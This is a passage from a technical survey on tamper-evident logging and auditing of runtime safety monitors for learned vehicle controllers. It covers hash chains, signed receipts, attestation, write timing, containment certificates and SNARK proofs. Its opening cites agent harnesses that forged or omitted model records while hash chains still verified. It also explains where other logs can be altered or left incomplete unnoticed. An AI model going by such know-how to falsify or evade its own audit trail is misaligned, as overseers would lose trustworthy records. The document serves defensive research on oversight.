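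The strict criterion seems justified. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. The hash chain in the drone system of Homaei and colleagues would also fail the criterion, unless somebody outside the system keeps its hashes.

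Records can also be incomplete without bad intent. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls. When the model requested several tools at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor its rejection. A vehicle's software could similarly fail to record proposals that it rejects as badly formed before they reach the monitor.

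Careful reading did not expose such changes reliably. One language model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. The researchers also kept a second record outside the harness, a ledger of the messages between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records worked much better, exposing 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raising no false alarms on 84 clean records. These results come from software agents, and nobody seems to have repeated the audit for vehicles or robots.

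### Receipts from the brakes

The other party to an action can be the second writer. In Sello, the protocol in Figuera's paper, a service that receives a request from an AI agent signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt contains the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log with witnesses. The agent and its operator cannot forge the receipt because neither has the service's key.

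Valid receipts do not prove that the owner has all of them. An agent that calls no participating service generates no receipts, and the owner cannot tell whether it was idle or working elsewhere. A log might also return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every test. Figuera suggests that the owner download and search the whole log, that services submit each receipt to several independent logs, or that the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. None of these measures would reveal a call for which a service never issued a receipt. No service had adopted the protocol when he published it, and he acknowledges that services have little reason to do so.

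None of these sources applies receipts to an actuator, so what follows is an inference. The vehicle's brake controller could hold a key from the brake supplier and sign a receipt for every command it receives. Each receipt would contain a counter, the command and the hash of the decision record that came with it. For the refusal at 25.5 m, the receipt would show a command of −5.0 m/s² and the hash b15c. If somebody later changed the decision to "learned controller continues", the record's hash would become 90d2 and no longer match the one in the receipt. Receipts without matching decision records would show that the vehicle had been running with its logger off.

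Most missing receipts leave a gap in the counter's numbering. The counter can't show that the latest ones are missing, so the brake controller's receipts also need anchors.

An actuator could even refuse commands that lack proof of a logged decision. This would be a mistake for brakes, since a broken logger could then prevent an emergency stop. The rule would work better in the motor controller, because a vehicle with its logger off could still brake but not accelerate.

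Ten receipts a second, at Sello's size of 467 bytes each, would take up about 17 MB per hour. Their weakness is that the brake controller is also in the operator's garage, where the operator might replace it, and a brake supplier owned by the vehicle's manufacturer is hardly independent. A receipt also records only the command that arrived, not why the monitor sent it.

### Logging in protected hardware

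A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. If the monitor and its logger run there, an operator with full administrator rights on the ordinary system still cannot edit the log unnoticed. The logger adds the hash of each record, $H(r_t)$, to a register:

$$v\leftarrow H(v\,\|\,H(r_t))$$

Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a chosen value. It works like the latest hash of a chain, except that the operator cannot recompute it to match a false history.

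To check the log, an auditor follows a procedure called remote attestation.

1. The auditor sends a fresh random number.
2. The protected environment signs this number together with the register's current value.
3. The vehicle sends the signature and the log.
4. The auditor recomputes the register from the log and compares the result with the signed value.

The random number prevents the vehicle from sending an old answer. If the operator has removed the last 50 records, the recomputed value does not match, even if the vehicle was offline when it wrote them. This would close much of the gap between anchors. However, such registers normally reset to zero after a restart, so the environment must also save the value in protected permanent memory to prevent a restart from erasing the evidence.

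Two systems work this way. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) protects virtual machines on AMD server processors. Its monitor runs at a higher privilege level than the guest's Linux system, which only passes the log on. *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) uses ARM TrustZone, which is common in embedded devices. It was tested on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, where it increased the protected system's start-up time from 285 to 376 ms. In both systems the registers are virtual, meaning that protected software maintains them instead of a separate chip.

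PS-UIE logs which program files receive permission to run, and PDRIMA logs hashes of the protected software and selected system calls. Neither system records control decisions. Adding switching decisions would be a natural extension, but it would need its own tests.

Attestation can prove that a device with a particular key had loaded a particular version of the monitor, and that its register held a particular value when the auditor asked. It does not prove that this version is free of bugs or that its sensor data was accurate. Code can also change in memory after loading. PDRIMA therefore rehashes long-running components at intervals, but it does not cover attacks that exploit the time between a check and the use of what was checked.

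It also excludes physical attacks, which is a serious limitation when the suspected forger has the vehicle in a workshop. In PDRIMA, a trusted third party supplies the software image, which contains the private key that signs the evidence. If that party were the manufacturer, it could sign false evidence about its own monitor.

Protected logging can still miss events. PS-UIE assumes that the less protected Linux system reports every event it should. PDRIMA ignores events that its policy has no rule for, which saves time but would be the wrong default for a decision log. For software agents, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway that executes the agent's actions in a trusted execution environment, so that an outsider can check that the gateway is unmodified. In a vehicle, this would show that the right monitor was running, but not that every command went through it. To ensure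 that, the motor controller would have to reject commands from any other source.

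## Logging within the timing limits of a control loop

The monitor in the braking example has 100 ms to read the sensors, run its check, write a record and send a command. It can store the record before or after it sends the command. Storing the record first ensures that the vehicle never acts on an unrecorded command, but a slow disk then delays the vehicle's reactions. Sending the command first avoids this delay, but a collision that cuts the power may destroy the records of the last moments before it.

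### Storing the record first

The strictest version of the first option comes from work on software agents. In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) describes a system in which an agent may make a payment only after a signed, hash-chained log has stored the decision that permits it. Arslan calls this rule "evidence before effect" and quotes the opposite rule from NovaFabric, another recorder for agents, whose logging "must never stall or fail the agent". Janus enforces its rule only when a proxy holds back the payment. An agent that uses its Python library has to wait voluntarily and could still pay if it ignored a refusal.

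To test the log, Arslan killed the coordinating process at every step of fourteen scenarios, such as a refused payment or an approval that never arrives. After each of the 225 kills, the restarted system reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted one. In a longer test, the process writing the log failed and recovered 81,033 times over 72 hours without corrupting the log. After a switch to a standby copy, one in 40 writes that the main writer had confirmed was missing from the copy, but the log still passed verification.

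These tests kill processes but leave the operating system running, so it can still store the data it has received. A collision that cuts the power stops both the processes and the operating system.

The rule added a median of 5.39 ms to a single step on a laptop, though the laptop's virtual disk may have confirmed writes too early. With 256 steps in progress at once, the median delay was 65.90 ms. A payment can wait that long, and Janus will deliver it after a restart, possibly twice. But a vehicle should discard a command that was still waiting at a restart, because the monitor checked it for a position the vehicle has since left.

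The proposal can also change during the wait. Arslan found that an approval for a payment of 100 could release 1,000,000, because Janus tied the approval to the attempt rather than the amount. The audit found no error, since each record was correct on its own. In a vehicle, the network might overwrite its proposal in shared memory while the monitor waits for the disk, so the monitor has to send the copy it recorded rather than the latest value.

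### What "stored" means

A program's write normally finishes once the operating system has the data in memory. A second operation, synchronization, waits until the drive confirms that it also has the data. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that any system that acts before synchronization finishes can lose the record of that action, whatever queues or cryptography it uses.

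Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, records decisions about requests to AI models and returns a signed receipt for each. The receipt states whether synchronization had finished. On a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip and four threads, signing a record and handing it to the operating system took a median of 0.14 ms. Synchronizing every record raised the median to 16.0 ms, and about one record in a hundred took 30 ms or more. Much of this was queueing, because the threads had to write one at a time. With a single thread the median was about 4 ms, which is the better comparison for a monitor that writes one record per period. (An earlier version of the system promised fast logging with cryptographic proofs of computation. The released program did not reproduce the reported performance, so Beshane removed the proofs and measured again.)

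A crash can also leave the last record incomplete. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for robots, does not cover recovery from an interrupted final write. When Beshane's prototype restarts, it deletes an incomplete last record but refuses to open a log that is damaged anywhere else. The prototype took 0.67 s to open and check 100,000 records. At that rate, checking the 13.1 million records from a year of driving an hour a day would take about a minute and a half, so a vehicle that restarts while moving has to start its fallback before it checks its log.

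### Memory cards that stall

A 4 ms delay is a small part of a 100 ms control period and hardly matters in slower processes. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026) describes a system in which the message log adds milliseconds of delay, while sampling and scheduling add seconds.

Flight controllers are a harder case because they often store their logs on SD cards. According to the documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot, most of the cards its developers tested pause several times a minute, each time delaying a write by several hundred milliseconds. If the buffer fills during a pause, the log loses data.

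A user's forum post, *SD card logging performance on Cube Orange*, reports benchmarks for one flight controller. In the first four runs, the card stored 307 to 330 kB per second, about 80 times the rate the braking vehicle's records need, but the slowest single write in each run took 129 to 204 ms. The table converts these delays into distance.

| Operation | Hardware | Time | Distance at 15 m/s |
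|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and hand to the operating system, four threads | Apple M4 Pro | 0.14 ms (median) | 2 mm |
| Sign and synchronize, one thread | Apple M4 Pro | about 4 ms (median) | 6 cm |
| Sign and synchronize, four threads | Apple M4 Pro | 16 ms (median) | 24 cm |
| Slowest write in a benchmark run | flight controller with SD card | 129 to 204 ms | 1.9 to 3.1 m |

The Apple figures come from software that handles AI requests and has no control loop, so they are weak evidence about a flight controller. The SD card figures come from the right kind of hardware, but from one user with one card.

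### Why the fallback must not wait

When the fallback takes over at 25.5 m, the vehicle stops with 1.90 m to spare in the worst case. At 15.2 m/s it covers that distance in 125 ms, so even the 129 ms write would use up the whole margin. If the vehicle held its speed while the brake command waited 204 ms for its record, the logging delay would cause it to hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

The monitor should therefore send a fallback command at once and store its record afterwards. It can treat the learned controller differently, because safety never depends on that controller's commands. This suggests a compromise in which only the learned controller needs a working log, but that is a design inference, and none of the systems in this section works this way.

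Let $c_k$ be the number of the latest record that the storage has confirmed when the monitor sends its command in period $k$. The learned controller may act only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}(\hat X_k,u_k,\Delta)\subseteq\mathcal{R}\quad\text{and}\quad k-c_k\le N$$

$N$ is the number of records that a crash may destroy while the learned controller is driving the vehicle. With $N=0$, the system holds each command until that command's record is saved, as in Janus. Without a limit on $N$, the vehicle could keep driving indefinitely after logging fails.

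$N=1$ would be too strict for the SD card, because a pause of a few hundred milliseconds would trigger the fallback. The vehicle would then brake at full force several times a minute, with other vehicles behind it. With $N=10$, the card can pause for most of a second without triggering the fallback, while a failed card triggers it after about a second.

Suppose a defective monitor accepts the proposal at 25.5 m, and the network keeps accelerating the vehicle until it hits the obstacle. At least 1.5 s pass between the wrong decision and the collision. If the limit on $N$ still works, the storage must have confirmed the record of that decision before the impact, so it would not be among the ten records at risk.

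The extra condition does not weaken the safety proof, because the proof holds whatever the reason for a takeover. If $N$ is at least 1, the monitor only compares two numbers and never waits for the card.

However, the compromise lets anyone who can fill the memory card stop the vehicle. Some fallbacks also can't run indefinitely. An aircraft can't keep pulling up until somebody replaces a card, so it would need a simpler autopilot that could land it. Finally, nothing limits the number of unstored records once the fallback is in control. If the log fails as the fallback takes over, the whole stop may go unrecorded unless the brake controller keeps signed receipts.

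Beshane's prototype stops when a write fails. That suits a service that can refuse requests, but if a monitor stopped, nothing would be left to switch between the controllers. The equivalent for the vehicle is to hand control to the fallback and keep the monitor running.

### Storage and signatures for one vehicle

A decision record with its numbers and hashes fits into about 400 bytes. Ten records a second then produce these amounts of data.

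| Data | Size per hour |
|---|---|
| 36,000 records of 400 bytes | 14.4 MB |
| A 64-byte signature on every record | 2.3 MB |
| A 64-byte signature on one tree head every 10 s | 23 kB |

Logging for an hour a day produces 5.3 GB of records a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. Signing every record adds 16%, while signing only the tree heads adds less than 0.2% and can happen outside the control loop. Until the next signature, the newest records are protected by the hash chain and the erasure of its keys. Buffering the records during a half-second pause of the card takes only 2 kB, so decision records should easily survive such pauses if they have their own buffer.

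### Ellipsis and the drone's overflowing log

General-purpose loggers record far more, but on a flight controller they can lose much of it. *Ellipsis* (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, 2022) tested Linux Audit, which logs system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file or writing to a motor output. The tests used a Raspberry Pi 4 with a real-time version of Linux, a sensor board, and the quadcopter version of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. The main control loop ran 100,000 times at each of four rates from 100 to 400 Hz.

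Linux Audit lost events at every rate above 100 Hz. Each system call adds an entry to a buffer, and a program without real-time priority empties it. That program did not get enough processor time, so the buffer was almost full for most of the run. Its capacity was already set to 50,000 entries, the most the Raspberry Pi could manage without crashing. Slowing the control loop would have reduced the losses but could have made the quadcopter less stable.

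A control program does nearly the same thing in every cycle, and Ellipsis uses this repetition to reduce the number of log entries in three steps.

1. Before deployment, engineers run the program and extract the sequences of system calls that keep recurring. The most common sequence in ArduPilot's main task had 14 calls and made up 95% of the cycles.
2. They run it again to measure how long each sequence normally takes. The calls, their relevant arguments and the timing together form a template.
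3. During operation, the kernel compares each call with the templates. If a whole sequence matches, it logs one entry for the sequence. If anything differs, it logs every call in full.

Ellipsis used three templates, which took up 2 kB of memory. It lost no events at any of the four rates, and the buffer was never more than 2% full. Over 250 seconds it cut the log by 740 MB, or 80%. A variant that also merges consecutive matches into one entry cut the log by 93%. For a camera program with more varied behavior, Ellipsis reduced the log by 81 to 98%. Without any reduction, the drone's log would grow by about 13 GB an hour, roughly 900 times as fast as the braking vehicle's decision records.

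Ellipsis added slightly less delay than Linux Audit alone because it wrote less. When the team made every template fail at its last call, Ellipsis's average overhead was 5% higher than Linux Audit's. At real-time priority, auditing a single call took at most about 60 µs. That is negligible in a 100 ms period, but fourteen such calls could take a third of a 2.5 ms cycle. Bansal and colleagues consider Ellipsis unsuitable for hard deadlines, which require a proven upper limit on the delay, not just a measured one.

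Templates would be a poor way to compress decision records, which need exact times and an entry for every period.

The audit log is useful beside the decision log, however, because it covers other programs. In one test, a malicious program overwrote the quadcopter's throttle signals immediately after each update from ArduPilot. Ellipsis condensed ArduPilot's normal calls and kept the intruder's in full. A decision log would have shown only the correct commands. (An intruder who makes enough unusual calls could still fill the buffer, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge.)

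### Signing at once and storing later

Ellipsis does not make its log tamper-evident. It assumes that nobody can alter entries in the buffer and that they then go to a tamper-proof store. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, which does make logs tamper-evident. Nitro computes an authentication tag for each entry inside the Linux kernel as the event happens, then replaces the key, so a later intruder cannot alter the entry unnoticed while it waits in memory. It moves entries between two buffers every 200 ms and passes them on for storage once a second.

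Like Hoang and colleagues' system, Nitro combines the tags into one running value, but it occasionally stores an encrypted copy of it. If somebody alters the log, the auditor can find the last copy that still matches and trust everything before it. Without the encryption, an intruder could delete recent entries and restore an older tag.

In seven stress tests, Nitro lost 0 to 2.2% of the log data, while the system of Hoang and colleagues lost 31 to 98%. The tests ran on virtual machines with 36 processor cores and 300 GB of memory, and none involved a real-time deadline. Even a 2% loss would be too much for a decision log. A variant, Nitro-R, deletes repeated entries before it signs the rest. Zhao and colleagues recommend the version without deletion for critical infrastructure, and the same choice makes sense for a vehicle.

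The principle still applies to a monitor that tags its own records and leaves storage to a separate program. Storing an 8-byte tag like Nitro's once a second would add only 29 kB an hour.

Zhao and colleagues treat a signed entry as equally secure in memory or on disk, because their intruder can delete it from either. The location matters much more in a collision, where a power failure can erase the memory but not the disk. With Nitro's settings, a vehicle could lose a little over a second of records. A small backup battery that kept the logger running for another two seconds would probably save most of them.

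## How an auditor re-checks a switching decision

After confirming that a record is genuine, an auditor still has to check whether the monitor decided correctly given the values in it. The auditor can rerun the monitor's check, examine stored numbers that prove its result, or verify a cryptographic proof that the monitor computed the result correctly. Each successive method requires more work from the vehicle so that the auditor needs less.

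| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | the full record, the monitor's program and a computer that runs it in the same way | that the program applies the right rule |
| Certificate | the two sets and the numbers that prove containment | that the first set covers every reachable state and the second is recoverable |
| Cryptographic proof | the decision, a short proof and a verification key | the translation of the check into equations, and whoever generated the keys |

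### Replaying the refusal at 25.5 m

For record 48,213 of the braking example, replay has five steps.

1. The auditor confirms with an inclusion proof that the record belongs to a log whose tree head the witnesses signed.
2. The auditor fetches the monitor program, version 12 of the vehicle model and version 4 of the recoverable set from an archive, and compares the program's hash with the one in the record.
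3. The program receives the recorded inputs: 25.5 m and 15.0 m/s with their error bounds, the proposed +2.0 m/s², and the learned controller as the one in charge.
4. The auditor compares the results with the record. The vehicle should end the period at 23.47 m and 15.4 m/s with a margin of −0.246 m, and the fallback should take over.
5. The auditor checks that the command was −5.0 m/s² and that the next record begins with the fallback in charge.

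If everything matches, the monitor followed its program, but the program may still be wrong. A monitor that wrongly used the point estimate would have accepted the proposal, and replaying it would reproduce the same mistake. An auditor therefore also needs a second program that someone else wrote from the published rule. This program is a few lines of code for the braking vehicle but a substantial project for the racing car's reachable sets.

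An auditor cannot detect a consistent forgery by replaying the record. If somebody changes the logged distance to 30 m and adjusts the margin and the decision to match, the new record replays without error. The auditor can detect the change only by comparing the new record's hash with an outside copy of the original hash.

### Why a second run can differ from the first

The order in which a computer adds rounded numbers affects the result, as the drones' language model showed. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A different compiler or processor may add the numbers in a different order. For distances around 25 m, one rounding step is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ m in the 64-bit format and 2 micrometers in the 32-bit format. Such rounding differences can reverse the braking decision only if the margin is almost exactly zero, but an auditor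 who requires identical bits may find mismatches throughout a log that no one has falsified.

Aircraft engineers have the same problem when they run one control program on several computers and compare the outputs. *Verifiable Computing in Avionics for Assuring Computer-Integrity without Replication* (Reinhart, Luettig and colleagues, 2023) explains that requiring identical bits forces the computers to be so similar that they may share the same faults. If the outputs may differ within a tolerance, engineers have to find by trial a value that balances missed faults against false alarms. An auditor can be more flexible, because only the decisions have to match exactly. The margins may differ slightly, and a person can check the few decisions whose margin is smaller than the tolerance.

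In a longer computation, a rounding difference can change whether a box touches an obstacle, and so whether the program refines the box again. If the monitor rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, two computers may still reach different results in a close case, but an acceptance of the action by either one is a valid proof under the model.

When a monitor like the racing car's times out, the auditor has to run the recorded number of refinements and ignore the clock. The auditor can also continue refining, and if the smaller boxes don't overlap the obstacle, the takeover was correct under the rule but unnecessary. Replay can't establish whether the processor was too busy for another refinement, so a monitor that stops early and logs a timeout will pass unless somebody notices that it took less time than its limit.

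When a parallel program splits a sum across several threads and adds the parts as they arrive, two runs on the same computer may produce different totals. Programmers can fix the order of addition, but this usually makes the program slower.

Lost software is the hardest obstacle to overcome, because an auditor can use a hash to identify a program but not to recover it. Five years after an accident, the auditor needs the program, its libraries and something that behaves like the original processor, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. It would be sensible for manufacturers to give a regulator each version before it goes on the road, along with some recorded inputs and outputs for testing the archived copy.

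### An experiment with 2.9 million replayed steps

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested replay on the training logs of neural controllers for two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm. Liu trained each of eight networks per task in three ways, and a hash chain covered every simulation step and weight update. The verifier restarted the simulation from the recorded random seed, applied the recorded actions, and checked that each new state and reward exactly matched the recorded 32-bit values. An earlier version had compared only summary statistics, which could match even if individual steps did not.

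Liu reports that every recorded step replayed exactly, but the published counts show fewer checks than records, with 1,122,403 checks for 1,725,655 records on the first task and 1,742,570 for 2,544,513 on the second. Two of the three training methods produced identical runs, so the verifier may have checked those runs only once.

To test for tampering, Liu copied a log of 100,000 decisions and changed the reward in the first record without updating the hashes. The verifier rejected the copy at the first step because the hash didn't match. This tested the hash chain but not replay, which would require recomputing the hashes after the change so that only the simulation could reveal it. Replay should detect the change, since the simulation would produce the original reward.

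The result applies only partly to vehicles. Liu's verifier could replay both the log and the physics because the physics was simulated. An auditor can't replay the physics of a real drive, and so reruns only the monitor. Liu also used a single hardware and software configuration and acknowledges that replay on other hardware is untested, but an outside auditor will usually have different hardware. The paper is a preprint by one author, and its replay results cannot establish that the recorder logged what actually happened.

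### Numbers that prove containment

With a containment certificate, the auditor doesn't have to repeat the monitor's search. The best-developed example concerns zonotopes, a family of sets that reachability programs often use. A zonotope has a center $c$ and a generator matrix $G$, and it contains the points

$$c+G\alpha,\qquad -1\le\alpha_i\le 1$$

The measurement at 25.5 m is a zonotope, in this case a rectangle with center (25.5, 15.0) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.2). Zonotopes are convenient because a linear model maps one to another by multiplying the center $c$ and the generator matrix $G$ by a matrix. A disturbance that is also a zonotope adds its center to $c$ and its generators to $G$ as extra columns.

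Let set 1 be the reachable set and set 2 a recoverable set. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, prove that set 1 lies inside set 2 if there are a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\beta$ with

$$G_1=G_2\Gamma,\qquad c_2-c_1=G_2\beta$$

and if the absolute values in each row of $[\Gamma\ \beta]$ add up to no more than 1. To see why, take any point of set 1 and substitute the two equations:

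$$c_1+G_1\alpha=c_2+G_2(\Gamma\alpha-\beta)$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is at most 1 in absolute value, so no entry of $\Gamma\alpha-\beta$ can exceed its row sum. Every entry is therefore between −1 and 1, which is the condition for a point to be in set 2.

Suppose set 1 is a small rectangle and set 2 a slanted parallelogram:

$$G_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.4&0\\0&0.2\end{bmatrix},\quad G_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix},\quad c_2-c_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.1\\0.1\end{bmatrix}$$

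The monitor stores

$$\Gamma=\begin{bmatrix}0.4&-0.2\\0&0.4\end{bmatrix},\qquad \beta=\begin{bmatrix}0\\0.2\end{bmatrix}$$

The auditor multiplies $G_2$ by $\Gamma$ and gets $G_1$. The upper right entry, for instance, is 1 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. $G_2\beta$ is (0.1, 0.1), as required. The row sums are 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6 and 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the rectangle lies inside the parallelogram. It would still fit if the parallelogram shrank to 60% of its size around its own center.

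The whole check takes twelve multiplications and a few additions. Finding $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ generally requires solving a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) estimate in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* that the effort grows with the 3.5th power of the product of the two generator counts. If both counts double, finding $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ takes 128 times as long, while checking them takes only about four times as long.

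Certificates for larger systems are large. With six state variables, 30 generators in set 1 and 60 in set 2, $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ contain 1,860 numbers, or about 15 kB. Recording ten certificates a second would add 536 MB an hour to the 14.4 MB of decision records. The vehicle can leave them out if it records both sets, because the auditor can solve the linear program later. Rounding causes tiny errors in the equations, which exact fractions avoid.

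### When the search finds nothing

If the monitor finds no suitable $\Gamma$ and $\beta$, set 1 may still lie inside set 2. Containment requires only that each point of set 1 has suitable coefficients in set 2, but the certificate requires one linear formula that produces those coefficients for every point. Sometimes different corners need different formulas.

Sadraddini and Tedrake needed a computer search to find such a case. In their three-dimensional example, set 1 has three generators and set 2 has five. All the corners of set 1 lie inside set 2, yet no certificate exists until set 1 shrinks to 99.15% of its size. They also tested more than 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, comparing how far set 1 could grow before it left set 2 with how far it could grow before the certificate failed. The difference was under 1% for nearly 98% of them and never more than 10%. They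 found no counterexample in two dimensions. If the columns of $G_2$ are independent, as in the worked example, each point has only one possible set of coefficients, and the test is exact.

Kulmburg and colleagues explain why the test does so well by proving a limit on its error. Let $r$ be the factor by which set 2 would have to grow or shrink to just contain set 1, and $s$ the smallest value that the largest row sum can take. Then

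$$r\le s\le\sqrt{m}\,r$$

where $m$ is the number of generators of set 1, plus one if the centers differ. So $s\le 1$ proves containment and $s>\sqrt m$ disproves it. In the three-dimensional counterexample, $s$ is about 1.009 and $\sqrt m$ about 1.73, so the test leaves the question open.

A refusal can have its own, much simpler certificate, which is a single state in set 1 but not in set 2. For the refusal at 25.5 m, that state is the worst case of 23.47 m and 15.4 m/s. If the monitor refused only because its search found no certificate for accepting, there may be no such state. The takeover was still correct under a rule that requires a certificate for acceptance.

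No fast method can settle every case, as far as anyone knows. Zonotope containment is coNP-hard, which means that a short proof of containment for every contained pair would overturn a widely held belief in complexity theory. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that the problem stays hard in a more practical sense. The obvious exact method lists all the corners of set 1 and tests each one. Its running time grows roughly like the number of generators raised to the power of the dimension, and they prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. (The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which certain logic puzzles take exponential time.)

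A zonotope with 30 generators has up to about 293,000 corners in six dimensions and 142 million in twelve. A controller cannot test 293,000 corners within a control period, but an auditor with a week to check one disputed decision can.

*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster but approximate method. It samples points of set 1 and either finds one outside set 2 or reports that set 1 fits into an enlarged copy of set 2. The enlargement grows like $\sqrt{d/\log d}$ in $d$ dimensions, regardless of the number of generators. An auditor could use a sampled point outside set 2 as proof that an acceptance was wrong. A report that set 1 fits into the enlarged copy is less useful, because the monitor's rule requires containment in set 2 itself and the report has a small chance of being false.

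### Checking the provers

Froese and colleagues also connect zonotopes with neural networks. A zonotope's reach in a direction $x$ is a sum of terms like $\max(0,g\cdot x)$, plus a linear term for its center. A common type of neural network computes the same kind of sum. Checking whether set 1 sticks out of set 2 in some direction is therefore like checking whether a small network can ever output a positive number. The same hardness applies to a monitor that relies on a verified network.

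*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) reports that even neural network verifiers designed to give exact answers have bugs and rounding errors that an attacker could exploit. These programs are so complicated that proving one correct would be close to infeasible. Researchers instead modified one of them, Marabou, to produce a proof of each result that a much simpler program can check.

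The proof is a tree of cases. Marabou searches for an input that would make the network violate its specification, and splits the search into cases, such as whether a particular neuron is on or off. Each final case has a list of linear inequalities that, if the proof is correct, no input can satisfy. By the Farkas lemma, the inequalities in such a list can always be multiplied by constants and added to give a contradiction. For example, if one inequality requires $x\ge 3$ and another $x\le 2$, adding them gives $0\ge 1$. The checker needs only the multipliers for each case, and does the addition itself.

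The first checker was written in C++ with ordinary rounded arithmetic, so it could be wrong too. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote one in Imandra, a theorem prover that can also run programs. This checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved it correct. An auditor would then need to trust Imandra and a far smaller program instead of Marabou.

Komendantskaya illustrates her argument with a car that must stop in time, and its starting condition is the recoverable set of the braking vehicle. The network in her example has to brake at full force in every such state, which is safe but leaves a learned controller nothing to decide. (She calls it a toy example.)

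ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, keeps the proof and gives the controller more freedom. It starts from a model that somebody has proved safe in a theorem prover, and derives a formula that a monitor can evaluate during operation. For the braking vehicle, with $d$ and $v$ as the worst-case distance and speed, a suitable formula would be

$$u=-b\quad\text{or}\quad d-v\Delta-\tfrac12u\Delta^2>\frac{(v+u\Delta)^2}{2b}$$

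The method also proves that the model allows every step that satisfies the formula, so the safety proof covers those steps. This removes the risk that a programmer translated the rule incorrectly, though the auditor still relies on the model. The auditor puts the recorded numbers into the formula. For the refusal, $u$ is 2 rather than −5, and 23.47 is less than 23.72, so the monitor had to reject the proposal.

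### A proof without the inputs

An auditor could check a switching decision with a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a short proof that somebody carried out a computation correctly. Verifying the proof takes far less work than repeating a long computation, and the auditor doesn't need to see all the inputs.

1. Engineers translate the containment check into a system of equations, called a circuit.
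2. A one-time setup generates a proving key for the vehicle and a verification key for the auditor.
3. In each period, the vehicle solves the equations with the actual values and computes a proof from the solution.
4. The auditor verifies the proof with the verification key and the public values, such as the decision.

If the recorded decision doesn't satisfy the equations, a prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of passing.

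The braking check makes a small circuit. With the final distance $D$ in millimeters and the final speed $V$ in millimeters per second, the monitor can compute

$$M'=10{,}000\,D-V^2$$

which is 10,000 times the margin in millimeters. For $D=23{,}470$ and $V=15{,}400$ it is −2,460,000, or −246 mm. The square needs one equation, and the multiplication by a constant needs none of its own.

Checking the sign takes more equations. Circuits calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime $p$, so −2,460,000 becomes $p-2{,}460{,}000$, which looks like a huge positive number. To keep a negative result from passing as positive, the circuit has to write the result in binary, with an equation for each digit, which takes about 30 equations for distances up to 100 m. If the engineers leave them out, a dishonest monitor can prove that the fallback wasn't needed even when it was.

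*SNARK Circuit Design for Control Systems*, the abstract of a talk from the University of Stuttgart, mentions this risk of underspecified circuits. It also notes that loops have to be unrolled. A monitor that refines its boxes until time runs out would need a circuit for the largest possible number of refinements, and every proof would have to include all of them.

### Flight control in Stuttgart

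Reinhart and colleagues used a SNARK to control a laboratory model of an aircraft's elevator. They wanted to replace the second computer that normally exists only to catch the first one's hardware faults. One module reads the pilot's stick and signs the value together with a counter. A computer then calculates the elevator command and a proof. A third module moves the elevator if the proof is valid and otherwise holds it in position.

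The proof shows that the computer applied the control law correctly and that each input had a valid signature and the current counter value, because correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs would be useless. The controller's memory needs protection too, since each output depends on earlier ones. The computer therefore publishes a hash of its memory after every period, and the next proof has to start from memory with that hash. A latched monitor could carry its mode and countdown from one decision to the next in the same way. The proof cannot detect a sensor that signs a wrong value, so the team relies on comparing several sensors.

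The system detected the faults that the team introduced and an unplanned one, an integer overflow in their own code. It ran at 10 Hz on desktop processors, and generating the proofs was the main limit on speed. The braking vehicle runs at the same rate, but the controller in this test was only a first-order filter, which computes a weighted average of the old value and the new input.

The demonstration also had a weaker opponent than an auditor has. To save time, Reinhart and colleagues implemented elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind the proof, that were much smaller than usual. They calculated that a faulty computer would have a chance of at most 8 in a million of breaking the smallest curve within a second, even if the fault somehow made it run the best general attack. That is enough for random faults. By the same formula, however, one core of their processor would have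 an even chance after about five minutes, and somebody forging a log has far longer. An audit would need a full-size curve and therefore slower proofs. (They do not state which curve they used at 10 Hz.)

The setup is also a weakness for an audit, because the team used a version of the Groth16 proof system, in which anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup can forge proofs. A manufacturer must not run the setup alone, for the same reason that it shouldn't hold the first key of a forward-secure log.

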